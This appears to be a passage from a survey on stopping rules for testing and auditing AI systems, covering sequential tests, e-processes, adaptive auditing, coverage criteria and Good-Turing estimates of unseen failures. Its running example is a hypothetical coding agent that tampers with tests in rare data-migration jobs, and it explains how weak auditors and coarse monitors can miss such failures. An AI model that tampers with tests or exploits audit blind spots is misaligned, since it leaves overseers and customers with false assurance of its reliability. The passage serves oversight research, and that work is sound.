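*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the sequential test to AI agents, to check whether an agent still passes 90% of its tests after an update or has dropped to 80%. A fixed-size test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs about 52 if the pass rate is still 90%. The paper gives 34 trials for an agent that has dropped to 80%, but this looks too low because Wald's formula gives about 54.

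Passing Wald's test does not establish that an agent's failure rate is below 1%. The test is designed to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from a rate of 2%, and an agent at 1% would pass about 63% of the time. To claim a rate below 1%, the company has to make 1% the unacceptable rate and test for longer. The boundaries of 19 and 1/19 are approximations, and with them an agent at 2% passes about 5.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Using 20 and 1/20 keeps both error rates below 5% and raises the number of scenarios a perfect agent needs to pass the test from 194 to 198.

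The test's guarantees also depend on the auditor following the rule to the end and drawing every scenario from the same population. Real audits often break both conditions. The auditor may run out of money before reaching a stopping point, or see an odd result in one database task and try ten more like it.

### Betting against a hypothesis

A newer family of methods keeps Wald's ratio but treats it as a gambler's wealth. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the agent tampers in 2% of tasks or more. Before each scenario, the auditor stakes the whole sum on a bet that multiplies it by 1.0153 if the run is clean and by 0.25 if the agent tampers. At a tampering rate of exactly 2%, the bet is fair:

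0.98 × 1.0153 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1.

If the true rate is above 2%, the auditor loses money on average, so a large gain is evidence that the rate is below 2%. After s passes and f failures, the auditor's wealth equals Wald's Λ.

An e-process is any running measure of evidence with this property. Formally, it is a sequence of non-negative numbers E₀, E₁, E₂, ..., each computed from the results up to that point, such that if the hypothesis is true,

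the average of E at the moment of stopping is at most 1, for every stopping time.

A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only what the auditor has seen so far. It can be a budget limit or a hunch, and nobody has to write it down in advance. From this property follows Ville's inequality: if the hypothesis is true,

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

Suppose the auditor stops on reaching $20. If that happened more than 5% of the time under a true hypothesis, the average wealth at stopping would be more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, but by definition it can't exceed $1. So if the hypothesis is true, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the testing goes on. This 5% limit covers all the looks together, whereas an ordinary p-value has a 5% chance of misleading the auditor at each look.

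The number of clean scenarios needed depends on how the auditor bets. To support the original claim of a rate below 1%, the auditor can bet everything on a clean run each time, which multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 after a pass and leaves nothing after a failure. This bet reaches $20 after 299 clean scenarios, one fewer than the rule of three requires. A more cautious bet, tuned to an agent with a rate of 0.25%, needs 397 clean scenarios, but the auditor can continue after a failure by adding about 184 passes to the requirement. The threshold of 1/α covers testing of unlimited length, so it can be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses how much stricter it is when the testing has a known maximum length.

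A second auditor can also continue where the first one stopped. If the company's own tests turned $1 into $8 and an outside body then multiplies that by 3, the combined evidence is $24, which crosses the threshold. Ramdas and Wang show that this remains valid even if the outside body saw the first results before deciding to continue and designing its bets. But the company must report its true balance. If it lost money on its first set of scenarios, it can't start again at $1 and report only the second. The system must also stay the same. A repaired agent is a new system, so its evidence starts from $1.

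### Choosing cases along the way

Each bet has to be fair, given everything that has happened so far. The auditor can therefore choose the next case based on earlier results, as long as the hypothesis limits what can happen on that case. The hypothesis that the overall tampering rate is at least 2% doesn't limit what can happen on a particular case. An agent could tamper in half of all database jobs and never in a spelling correction, so an auditor who chose only spelling corrections would quickly build up winnings by betting against a true hypothesis.

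One way around this is to select cases with known probabilities and correct the estimate for them. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates a new model's average score on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. The evaluator uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, and gives those a higher chance of selection. In one version, the evaluator divides the gap between each result and its prediction by the probability of selecting that question, so that favoring some questions doesn't distort the average. The resulting interval is valid whenever the evaluator stops, even if the predictions are poor, but the gain in speed is less reliable. If some questions have a very small chance of selection, a single answer can change the estimate a lot, so the evaluator has to bet cautiously. On some datasets,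 plain random sampling did better than the adaptive rules. *CELEUS* (2026) also builds intervals from e-processes for language models, and stops once the interval is narrow enough.

The other way is to change the hypothesis so that it covers every group of cases the auditor might choose. This suits a search for failures, where the average matters little.

### Zhou's two hypotheses

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed this idea in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* for audits in which people pick test cases as they go, often only 10 to 50 of them. The coding agent's third claim uses their definition of a failure mode, where ε is the smallest share of the distribution that a group must make up to count and q is the average score the group must reach. For the coding agent, an honest job scores 1 and a tampered one scores 0, with ε = 0.2% and q = 50%.

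The method tests two null hypotheses, a null hypothesis being one that a test tries to reject:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Every group with a share of at least ε scores q or better.
- The auditor's null is that this auditor will find a failure mode. From some case no later than the m-th onwards, every group the auditor samples scores below q.

The number m is the auditor's search budget. Rejecting the model's null means the system has failed the audit, and rejecting the auditor's null means it has passed.

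At each step, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random and scores the result. The auditor bets against the model's null from the start, winning money when the system fails. From the m-th case onwards, the auditor also bets from a separate account against the auditor's null, winning money when the system succeeds. Testing stops when either account reaches 1/α, or $20 at a 5% error rate. If the cases run out first, the audit is inconclusive.

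The agent tampers in 90% of the data-migration jobs described earlier. Suppose the auditor's bet multiplies the wealth by 1.8 when the agent tampers and by 0.2 when it doesn't. An auditor who suspects these jobs and samples only them could reach $34 after six tampered runs in a row, which is enough evidence to stop testing. If the auditor instead drew tasks at random, only about one in 200 would be such a job.

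The second account doesn't open until the m-th case. Zhou and colleagues prove that opening it earlier wouldn't help, because before then no test that is valid at every stopping time can have a higher chance of correctly passing a system than its permitted chance of wrongly passing one. If m is 40, for example, even 39 perfect results contribute nothing towards a pass. The proof compares two auditors who have sampled the same groups so far, one of whom will find a failure mode at the m-th case while the other never will. Their results before that case have the same distribution, so any test would pass the system equally often for both.

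After that, a system can pass quickly. Suppose the auditor of the coding agent draws tasks at random, and the bets in the second account pay 1.8 for an honest job and 0.2 for a tampered one. Six honest jobs in a row are enough, so the agent can pass at the 45th case. There is an 80% chance that the auditor has not seen any data-migration jobs by then.

### When a pass means robustness

This pass doesn't violate the method's error guarantee, because the two hypotheses can both be false. This happens when a failure mode exists but the auditor isn't going to find it. The hypotheses can't both be true, so the method can use the full 5% for each without correcting for testing two things at once.

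| Situation | Verdict "failure mode found" | Verdict "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| No failure mode exists | Wrong, at most 5% of the time | Correct |
| One exists and the auditor is sampling it from the m-th case on | Correct | Wrong, at most 5% of the time |
| One exists and the auditor does not find it | Correct | Allowed, with no limit on how often |

The guarantee doesn't cover the last row, which matters most to a customer. Formally, a pass is only evidence that, at some point after the budget ran out, the auditor was sampling a group on which the system met the required score.

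Zhou and colleagues also prove that a pass means more when the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent, which means that if a failure mode exists, the strategy eventually settles on groups that score below q. As m grows without limit, such an auditor's null is true exactly when a failure mode exists. Rejecting it then amounts to certifying that the system is robust across all groups of at least size ε.

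Several known strategies satisfy the condition. The simplest is to sample at random and train a second model on the results to predict where the system fails. Meeting the condition in practice is harder, because it is only guaranteed to hold eventually, and the theorem gives no value of m that is large enough for a particular system. Random sampling of the coding agent's tasks would reveal the data-migration problem after some thousands of cases, far more than an audit with a budget of 40 can cover. The audit also can't test whether its auditor is strong enough, and Zhou and colleagues leave the measurement of auditor quality to future work.

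If the auditor writes new cases instead of drawing them from real ones, a pass applies only to the mix of cases the auditor produces, which may differ from the mix that occurs in real use.

### Weak auditors in the experiments

Zhou and colleagues compared auditors on systems with known weaknesses. The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and physics. They simulated the answers so they could set the system's accuracy in each subject. In biology and physics it always met the required 85%. In chemistry, which makes up 187 of the questions, accuracy was 25–40% in the version with the largest degradation, 50–75% in the medium version and 60–77% in the version with the smallest. A fourth version had no failure mode. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, with m set to 40, and they repeated every setting 100 times.

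Some auditors followed a plan fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across known categories of question, and another used 30 extra questions to decide where to sample, then kept to that decision. The adaptive auditor was given no information about the categories. After every answer, it retrained a small model to predict which questions the system would get wrong, then sampled from the 5% rated most likely to be wrong. For comparison, an "oracle" auditor was given the location of the weakness.

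The auditors with fixed plans frequently passed the degraded systems. Chemistry makes up 42% of the questions, so they had enough chances to find the weakness there. But they never concentrated on chemistry, and good results in other subjects presumably diluted the bad ones. A larger search budget wouldn't help such an auditor, because its plan doesn't change in response to what it finds. Zhou and colleagues got similar results with budgets of 10 and 70. They warn that people could easily mistake such passes for evidence of robustness.

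The adaptive auditor found the failures much more often, and the oracle needed only about 15 to 25 questions. The best betting method adjusted its bets to the failure rate it was seeing and spread its initial stake over many possible starting points, so that losses during the early search didn't use it all up. No method reported a failure mode in the system that had none. That system usually passed, but a quick pass can be a sign of a weak auditor. The adaptive auditors needed many more questions to pass it than the weaker ones did, because they kept steering towards the questions on which it did worst, which made good results slower to accumulate.

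The second experiment used a real system that reads clinical notes and extracts information about patients' housing, substance use, safety and other social needs. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers to check. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement in single categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The required score was 83%, so the system would have passed an audit of its average even though 11 of the 28 categories were below that score.

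In 40 repetitions with up to 400 answers each, the results followed the same pattern. The adaptive auditor again did best among the auditors without inside knowledge, and it learned from the text alone to sample the weak categories most (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84). In both experiments the weaknesses covered a large share of the cases, so we can infer little from them about how an adaptive auditor would do against a weakness confined to rare cases, such as the agent's data-migration jobs.

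### Many streams at once

Some audits monitor many groups in parallel instead of searching among them. A company might monitor its coding agent separately in each of ten programming languages and want an alarm if the agent misbehaves in any of them. Under the standard method, a Bonferroni correction, the company keeps a separate account for each language and raises the threshold for each account from $20 to $200 to allow for ten chances of a false alarm.

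In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) studied two other ways of combining the accounts: averaging them and multiplying them. Suppose the agent misbehaves in only one language, whose account stands at $400, while the other nine have fallen to 50 cents each. The average is about $40, which crosses the $20 threshold, but the product is only 78 cents. If the agent misbehaves slightly in every language and all ten accounts stand at $1.50, the average is only $1.50, but the product is about $58. Multiplying requires the streams to be independent. The auditor doesn't know in advance which situation applies, so Bharti and colleagues put half of the initial stake on the average and half on the product.

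In simulations with 250 streams, when 1% of the streams were faulty, the product had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps, while the combined method was about as fast as the average. When 75% were faulty, the combined method raised the alarm within about 50 steps, nearly as fast as the product and well before the average. The same pattern appeared in tests on a medical image model. The model made biased predictions in eight of ten groups of images, and the product and the combined method detected this first. After the bias was corrected in every group except colon endoscopy, the average and the Bonferroni method were fastest, with the combined method close behind.

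These tests only collect evidence against the hypothesis that everything works, so they can raise an alarm but can't show that the system works. A month without an alarm may mean that the system is fine or that evidence of a problem is building up slowly.

### Findings that are not real

An auditor who searches widely also risks reporting patterns that don't exist. A Google DeepMind team measured this risk for AI agents that investigate other models in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agents looked for general patterns, such as a model writing longer recipes in French than in English for certain dishes. The team then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For the methods that relied on an agent's judgment, the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported patterns that are not real) was between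 40% and nearly 100%.

E-processes also help limit false discoveries when an auditor tests many patterns. The auditor keeps an account for each of K suspected patterns, ranks the accounts by wealth and reports the patterns with the top k accounts, where k is the largest number for which the k-th account holds at least K/(kα) dollars and α is the tolerated false discovery rate. With 50 suspected patterns and a tolerance of 10%, a single finding needs $500, but ten findings need only $50 each. This procedure keeps the expected false discovery rate at or below α even if the patterns overlap. When the team added it to the agents' methods, the false discovery rate fell to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36%.

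Much of that loss may come from having to fix K before the search starts. The team's method, DISCO, instead uses the number of patterns the auditor actually tested. That would normally let earlier results influence the threshold, so DISCO limits how long the auditor can pursue each pattern. In its main version, it also hides the model's outputs from the agent that chooses what to test next and shows that agent only a rough grade of the evidence. DISCO found more real patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

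In an oversight loop, controlling the false discovery rate mainly protects the repair step, since developers who trust an unreliable auditor will spend time fixing problems that their system doesn't have. It doesn't make a passing result safer to rely on, because the rate covers only the failures the auditor reports. An auditor who misses every failure mode and reports nothing has a false discovery rate of zero.

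## Stopping when the tests cover enough

The methods so far end testing when the results are convincing. Software engineers often stop instead when the tests have exercised enough of the program. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding how much is enough. Zhu, Hall and May define it in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* as a function that takes a program, its specification and a test set, and returns either a yes-or-no verdict or a score between 0 and 1. Neither depends on whether the program gave the right answers, so a test set can be fully adequate even if the program fails every test in it.

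### Full coverage of a wrong program

Suppose the coding agent moves a customer's records to a new database, and a short program then checks the migration. The program should accept it only if every old record is in the new database and no errors occurred.

```python
def migration_ok(old, new, errors):
    lost = len(old) - len(new)
    if lost > 0:
        complete = False
    else:
        complete = True
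    clean = True
    if len(errors) > 0:
        clean = False
    return complete and clean
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they produce, so full coverage requires each "if" to be true in some test and false in another. Two tests are enough for 100% on both measures: a migration that lost one record without an error, and a complete migration with two errors. The program correctly rejects both, but a program that rejected everything would also pass, because neither test is a successful migration.

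Path coverage is stricter and requires a test for every route through the program. This program has four routes, and two more tests cover the rest, one with a flawless migration and one with both a lost record and two errors.

In mutation testing, testers plant small faults in the program and check whether any test then gives a different result. If they change the condition on errors from "more than 0" to "more than 1", all four tests give the same results as before, because none of them has exactly one error. The tester now knows to add a complete migration with a single error. (Some auditors of AI systems do something similar by planting a defect in a model to see whether an audit finds it.)

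The program passes all five tests and is still wrong, because it compares the number of records instead of the records themselves. If the migration loses Bob's record and copies Ann's twice, the program accepts it. Coverage can't expose this fault, because it measures which lines the tests run, and the program has no line that compares the records. Planted faults don't help much either, because any altered version that still compares only the counts treats this migration exactly like a flawless one.

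### When a pass would prove correctness

Zhu and colleagues begin their survey with Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that the right kind of test could in fact show their absence. Their argument requires two properties of the adequacy criterion:

- It is reliable if all adequate test sets agree, so that the program passes either all of them or none.
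- It is valid if, for every error in the program, some adequate test set reveals it.

Passing one adequate test set proves a program correct if every possible error would be revealed by some adequate set and all adequate sets give the same result. An incorrect program would fail at least one adequate set, and therefore all of them.

For the migration checker, branch coverage is valid but not reliable. The program passes the first two tests, which form an adequate set. If we add the migration that duplicated Ann's record, the set is still adequate, but the program fails. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion is both valid and reliable, and turned to practical approximations.

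Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, asked which properties any sensible criterion should have, stated them as axioms, and found that only two of five proposed criteria satisfied them all. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland list several of these axioms. For example, some test set that leaves out possible inputs should be adequate, and an empty set never should be. Monotonicity requires that adding tests to an adequate set never makes it inadequate. The rule "stop when we find fewer than 50 errors per 1,000 hours" breaks this axiom, since another hour of testing might turn up a cluster of errors. Frankl and Weyuker (1988), in *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria*, point out that most path-based criteria cannot be met for some programs, because those programs contain paths that no input can follow.

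### Neuron coverage

These measures don't work well for a language model, because the code that runs it executes largely the same instructions for every prompt. The differences in behaviour come from the model's parameters. Researchers therefore looked for something inside the network to count. The best-known measure is neuron coverage, introduced in 2017 with the tool DeepXplore. It is the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test.

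One problem is that full coverage can be very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, so a developer who stopped there would have tested very little.

Higher coverage is also a poor sign that tests will find faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests to increase neuron coverage. In most of their experiments, higher coverage meant fewer defects found and less natural test inputs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports a similar result for a more elaborate measure. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images, coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network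 fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the many faults earlier studies attributed to high coverage were more likely found because of the adversarial search those studies used.

Most of this work concerned image models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on language models, including Llama-2, BERT and T5. They added two kinds of altered text to a test set: adversarial inputs that changed the model's answer, and harmless noise that did not. The adversarial inputs raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the noise, so nearly all the increase came from the inputs being new, not from the errors they caused. The measures were better at judging variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, they correctly ranked a varied set of texts above sets of near-copies of a few texts. Neuron coverage might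 therefore help an auditor notice that 300 scenarios are too similar, but it gives little reason to think the scenarios would expose tampering.

NLC, one of the newer measures in that study, also has a problem that Weyuker's axioms would rule out. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) noted in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC is not monotonic and can depend on the order of the tests. Ren and colleagues saw this in practice when adding inputs often lowered the NLC score.

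### Covering scenarios and specifications

The alternative is to cover the situations a system may face. An auditor of the coding agent might list eight kinds of task, six programming languages, five sizes of repository and four testing tools. Eight well-chosen scenarios can include every item on those lists at least once. But the items combine in 960 ways, and 300 scenarios cover at most 31% of the combinations. A coverage claim therefore means little unless it states what was counted.

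In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured how much it matters how finely situations are defined. For models that recognise physical activities from wearable sensors, they estimated what share of real use falls into situations with fewer than a set number of examples in the data. On a public dataset, defining a situation by activity alone gave 14 situations. Adding the sensor's orientation and the intensity of movement gave 78, and the under-represented share rose. With even finer categories, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share among 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis, though few diagnoses could have reached five in so small a sample.

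A high share is a reason to collect more data, but it doesn't show that the model fails in those situations. Pal and colleagues split overall accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in well-represented situations + B × accuracy elsewhere,

where B is the under-represented share. If a model generalises well, the two accuracies may be close even when B is 95%.

Auditors can also work from a written specification, checking that the tests exercise each requirement. For the migration checker, a tester who read the requirement that every old record be in the new database would at least think to try replacing one record with another. Specification coverage can therefore reveal missing code, which statement coverage can't. It works less well for broad rules. A rule that the coding agent must never tamper with tests applies to every job, yet a single scenario is enough to count it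 as covered. All 300 scenarios in the original audit covered this rule, but none included a faulty test, which was the situation in which the agent tampered.

### Adequacy and confidence

Adequacy describes how much the tests exercised, while confidence concerns how likely the system is to fail in use. The migration checker has full path coverage whether one migration in ten duplicates a record or only one in a million does.

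Tests can also justify confidence in a program without being adequate. If the program handles 3,000 randomly chosen migrations correctly, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1%. But if only one migration in 10,000 reports an error, there is a 74% chance that those tests never ran the line that handles errors. That may not matter much to the customer unless migrations later start reporting errors more often.

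The same distinction applies between tests designed to find faults and tests sampled from real use. Sampling lets auditors estimate the failure rate, and it also tends to find the faults that users meet most often. Suppose the coding agent has one fault that affects 1% of tasks and ten rare faults that affect 0.01% each. A random sample of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of exposing the common fault, and fixing it would cut the failure rate from 1.1% to about 0.1%. Experts who found and fixed all ten rare faults but missed the common one would cut the rate only to 1%.

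Searching works better than random sampling when there are many rare faults. If the same 1% came from a hundred faults at 0.01% each, 300 random tasks would expose about three of them, and fixing those would leave a failure rate of 0.97%. If experts found half of the faults, fixing them would leave 0.5%. Auditors who have the resources for both would do well to search first, then sample to measure the new rate.

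### Counting kinds of failure

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, found a way to get from coverage to a probability by borrowing from ecology. Ecologists who catch animals in a forest want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, gives a simple answer:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of cases and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, shuffle the cases into a random order. The last case is new if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample, and the probability of that is f₁/n. The next case drawn should have nearly the same chance of being new.

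If 300 runs of the coding agent produced several kinds of failure, four of which occurred only once, the chance that the next run shows a new kind would be about 4 in 300, or 1.3%. The chance that the next run fails at all is different, because the known kinds could also recur.

Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make software crash. Here the "species" were mainly the different paths that inputs take through the code. After 12 hours of testing an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 8 in 10 million. The time since the last discovery was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second, which would have suggested that discoveries were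 becoming more likely.

Without any crashes, an estimate based on kinds of failure would be zero. Counting paths avoids this. In Böhme's scheme the first crash would count as a new species, so the chance of a new species is at least as large as the chance of a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the chance of a new species as an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error, but the bound is loose. If the inputs had been independent draws, the rule of three would have given a bound about 150 times lower, because its numerator is 3 and this estimate's is 447. The fuzzer's inputs were not independent, because it chose them based on earlier results. That also makes the Good-Turing estimate less reliable, but in Böhme's experiments on six programs the estimate's errors were fairly small. The estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate,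 and attackers may use others.

Estimating how many kinds exist in total is harder. A related formula gave an estimate of about 6,400 paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at 24 hours, but after a week the fuzzer had found 5,392. A tester who stopped after a day would have thought 98% of the paths were covered, when the true figure was at most about 95%.

The Good-Turing estimate also varies a lot in small samples. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a rule based on it alone can stop too early. Checking the estimate repeatedly adds the same problem as checking p-values after every case.

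Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solved the second problem with the betting approach in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The tester bets that the next session won't show a new kind of failure. Early bets tend to lose because almost every failure is new at first, so the tester divides the initial stake among bets that start at different times. The chance of meeting a new kind of failure never rises as the list of known kinds grows, so an upper bound that held for earlier sessions still holds for the next one, and the guarantee holds however the tester decides when to stop.

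In a test of the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, roughly 15% contained a failure. The failures fell into 538 kinds, based on an AI judge's descriptions. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. At that point, unseen kinds could still account for up to two-thirds of all failures. Using a cheaper labeller with careful spot checks cut the number of sessions needing a reliable label to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

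The result depends heavily on how finely the judge divides failures. With 538 kinds among several hundred failures, many failures will look new even if a developer would treat them as the same problem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that grouping text by its wording has a similar effect, because it separates paraphrases and so raises the Good-Turing estimate. A developer could also make the chance of a new kind of failure look small by using only a few broad categories. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it, which gives the categories a practical meaning but requires knowing what the fixes prevent.

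The bound also counts all failures equally, whether a formatting error or a deleted database. For ordinary programs, *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) estimates the worst case by extrapolating from the largest differences in resource use found in testing.

### Proving part and sampling the rest

Another way to gain confidence is to prove that the system works on some of its inputs and test only on the others. Suppose a proof covers everything except a share w of use. If the system fails on a fraction q of the remaining inputs, its overall failure rate is w × q. To show that this rate is at most τ, the tester needs about

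3w / τ

clean cases from the unproved part, compared with 3/τ from the whole. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of a required failure rate of one in a billion. Sampling alone takes 3 billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but 0.1% of use, 3 million are enough.

One example is a safety monitor that an automated solver can prove correct for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of use. For larger inputs, the monitor's answer depends on a condition that the solver may be unable to analyse. Only about one in 176 randomly drawn inputs reaches that condition, so a tester would need 3,000 random runs without a failure to show an overall failure rate below 0.1%. Drawing only inputs of 50 or more reduces that to fewer than 20.

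The tool DiSE decides as it goes whether to attempt another proof or run more samples. On 126 small programs from a collection of verification problems, it calculated the exact rate for 59, while a method that relied on proof did so for 51. Sampling alone never gave an exact rate, but its typical margin of error was smaller than DiSE's (0.0005 against 0.0030). Combining proof and sampling is most useful when failures are rare and confined to a small part of the input space.

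DiSE handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and a known use distribution. Language models are very different from such programs, so proof is more realistic for the ordinary software around the model. Suppose engineers could prove that a lock on the test files makes tampering impossible in 90% of customers' tasks. If the agent then passed 300 scenarios drawn from the other 10%, the upper bound on its overall tampering rate would be 0.1%. Without the proof, reaching that bound would take 3,000 scenarios. The bound would double if the unlocked share of tasks grew to 20%. If the agent could bypass a test without touching the locked files, the proof would no longer rule out tampering in the 90%, and those tasks would need testing too.

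## Stopping when further rounds change nothing

Testing often ends simply because the last few rounds found nothing new, without full coverage or a proof. Researchers have studied this kind of stopping closely in active learning, where a program learning to classify cases chooses which ones a person should label next.

### Active learning

Suppose the company wants a cheap classifier that scans its coding agent's logs for tampering. An expert labels a small batch of logs, the company trains the classifier on them, and a program picks the logs with the least certain classifications for the next batch. This can take far fewer labels than random selection if the company stops at the right time. Stopping too early leaves it with a poor classifier, and stopping too late wastes the expert's time. Measuring accuracy on a separate set of labelled logs could show when to stop, but it uses up the labels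 that the method was meant to save. Most stopping criteria are therefore based on signs that learning has slowed.

One sign is falling confidence. Vlachos (2008), in *A Stopping Criterion for Active Learning*, found that a classifier's average confidence on a set of cases tends to rise while new labels add information, and to peak around the time performance levels off. It then falls, as the program starts selecting cases that the classifier was confident about and got wrong. If Cₜ is the average confidence after round t, the rule is to stop after a consistent drop, such as three in a row:

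Cₜ < Cₜ₋₁ < Cₜ₋₂ < Cₜ₋₃.

This rule comes with no guarantee, and an unlucky first batch can trigger it too early. *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2014) tested it on 11 datasets. On a collection of newsgroup articles, it stopped after an average of 181 labels with an F1 score of 18 out of 100, when 678 labels would have given 61. On a spam collection, it used all 56,000 labels, although 2,100 gave almost the same score.

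Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker's own rule compares successive classifiers on 2,000 cases that nobody has to label. It measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ),

where Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters when tampering is rare, since two classifiers that each flag a random 2% of logs agree 96% of the time. Labelling stops when κ, averaged over the last three pairs of successive classifiers, exceeds 0.99. Across the 11 datasets, this rule used about 2,150 labels on average and scored 81.7, compared with 81.3 for training on all the labels, about 28,500 on average.

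Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, later proved what such agreement guarantees. If κ between two successive classifiers exceeds T, their F1 scores on those cases differ by at most

4(1 − T) / T,

which is about 0.04 for T = 0.99. This limits the change in the score, not how bad the score can be. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 logs contain tampering. In half of them the agent edited a test file, and in the other half it changed a setting so that the tests never ran. If two successive classifiers catch all the edited files and none of the changed settings, κ is 1 and the score has stopped changing, but it has stopped at 0.67. More rounds might not help, because the program asks about logs the classifier is unsure of, and the classifier may be quite sure that a changed setting is harmless.

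*Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) warns that if the comparison set is systematically biased, agreement on it may be weak evidence of agreement in use.

A third group of criteria puts a bound on how much one more label can change the expected error. Ishibashi and Hino (2020), in *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds*, consider models that keep a probability distribution over possible predictors and update it with each label. If qₜ is the distribution after t labels, then

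error before − error after ≤ D(qₜ ‖ qₜ₊₁) + C,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new label moved the distribution. The constant C depends on the range of the loss. For losses between 0 and 1 it is about 0.24, so the bound allows a sizeable improvement even when a new label changes nothing. Ishibashi and Hino therefore don't wait for the bound to become small. They use a statistical test to judge whether the series of bounds has converged.

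Their follow-up, *Stopping Criterion for Active Learning Based on Error Stability* (2021), replaces this with a bound that shrinks to zero as the distribution settles. Labelling stops when the bound falls below a chosen fraction of its first value. Both results hold even though the program chooses its own cases, an advantage over bounds that assume independent draws. But they concern the change from one label to the next, so a model that has stopped learning and is wrong 30% of the time would satisfy them.

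### When to stop reading documents

Researchers have tested stopping rules most thoroughly in document review. Medical researchers summarising evidence, and lawyers who must hand over relevant papers, often face collections too large to read in full. A program ranks the documents, people read from the top, and their decisions about relevance improve the ranking. Reviewers usually aim for a certain level of recall, the share of all relevant documents found so far. They can't observe recall until they have read everything, but researchers can replay finished reviews to see which rules would have worked.

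*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of stopping rule. Heuristic rules rely on general patterns, such as a falling rate of discovery, while certification rules use a random sample to give a statistical guarantee.

A common heuristic in screening documents for a systematic review is to stop after 50 irrelevant ones in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, replayed 21 reviews 100 times each, with a target of finding 95% of the relevant documents. The heuristic saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the target 39% of the time. Under another rule, reviewers estimate the total number of relevant documents from an initial random sample and stop when they have found nearly that many. This rule missed the target about as often, and most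 commonly saved no work, because reviewers who overestimate the total keep looking for documents that don't exist.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's alternative is to stop following the ranking at some point and read a random sample of what remains. Let N be the number of unread documents when sampling starts, n the number sampled and k the number of those that are relevant. Let K be the smallest number of relevant documents that could have been left if recall is still below the target. The reviewers stop when

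P(X ≤ k) < 5%, where X ~ Hypergeometric(N, K, n).

Reviewers stop when a random sample of the unread documents contains so few relevant ones that the result would be unlikely if they were still short of the target. The rule missed the target in 3.3% of runs, but it saved only 15% of the reading. It requires the most extra reading when few relevant documents exist. One collection had 47 among 5,999. Reviewers met the target once they had found 45, but to confirm it they had to rule out 3 or more relevant documents among the 5,029 still unread. They would have had to read about 3,200 of those at random without finding a relevant one.

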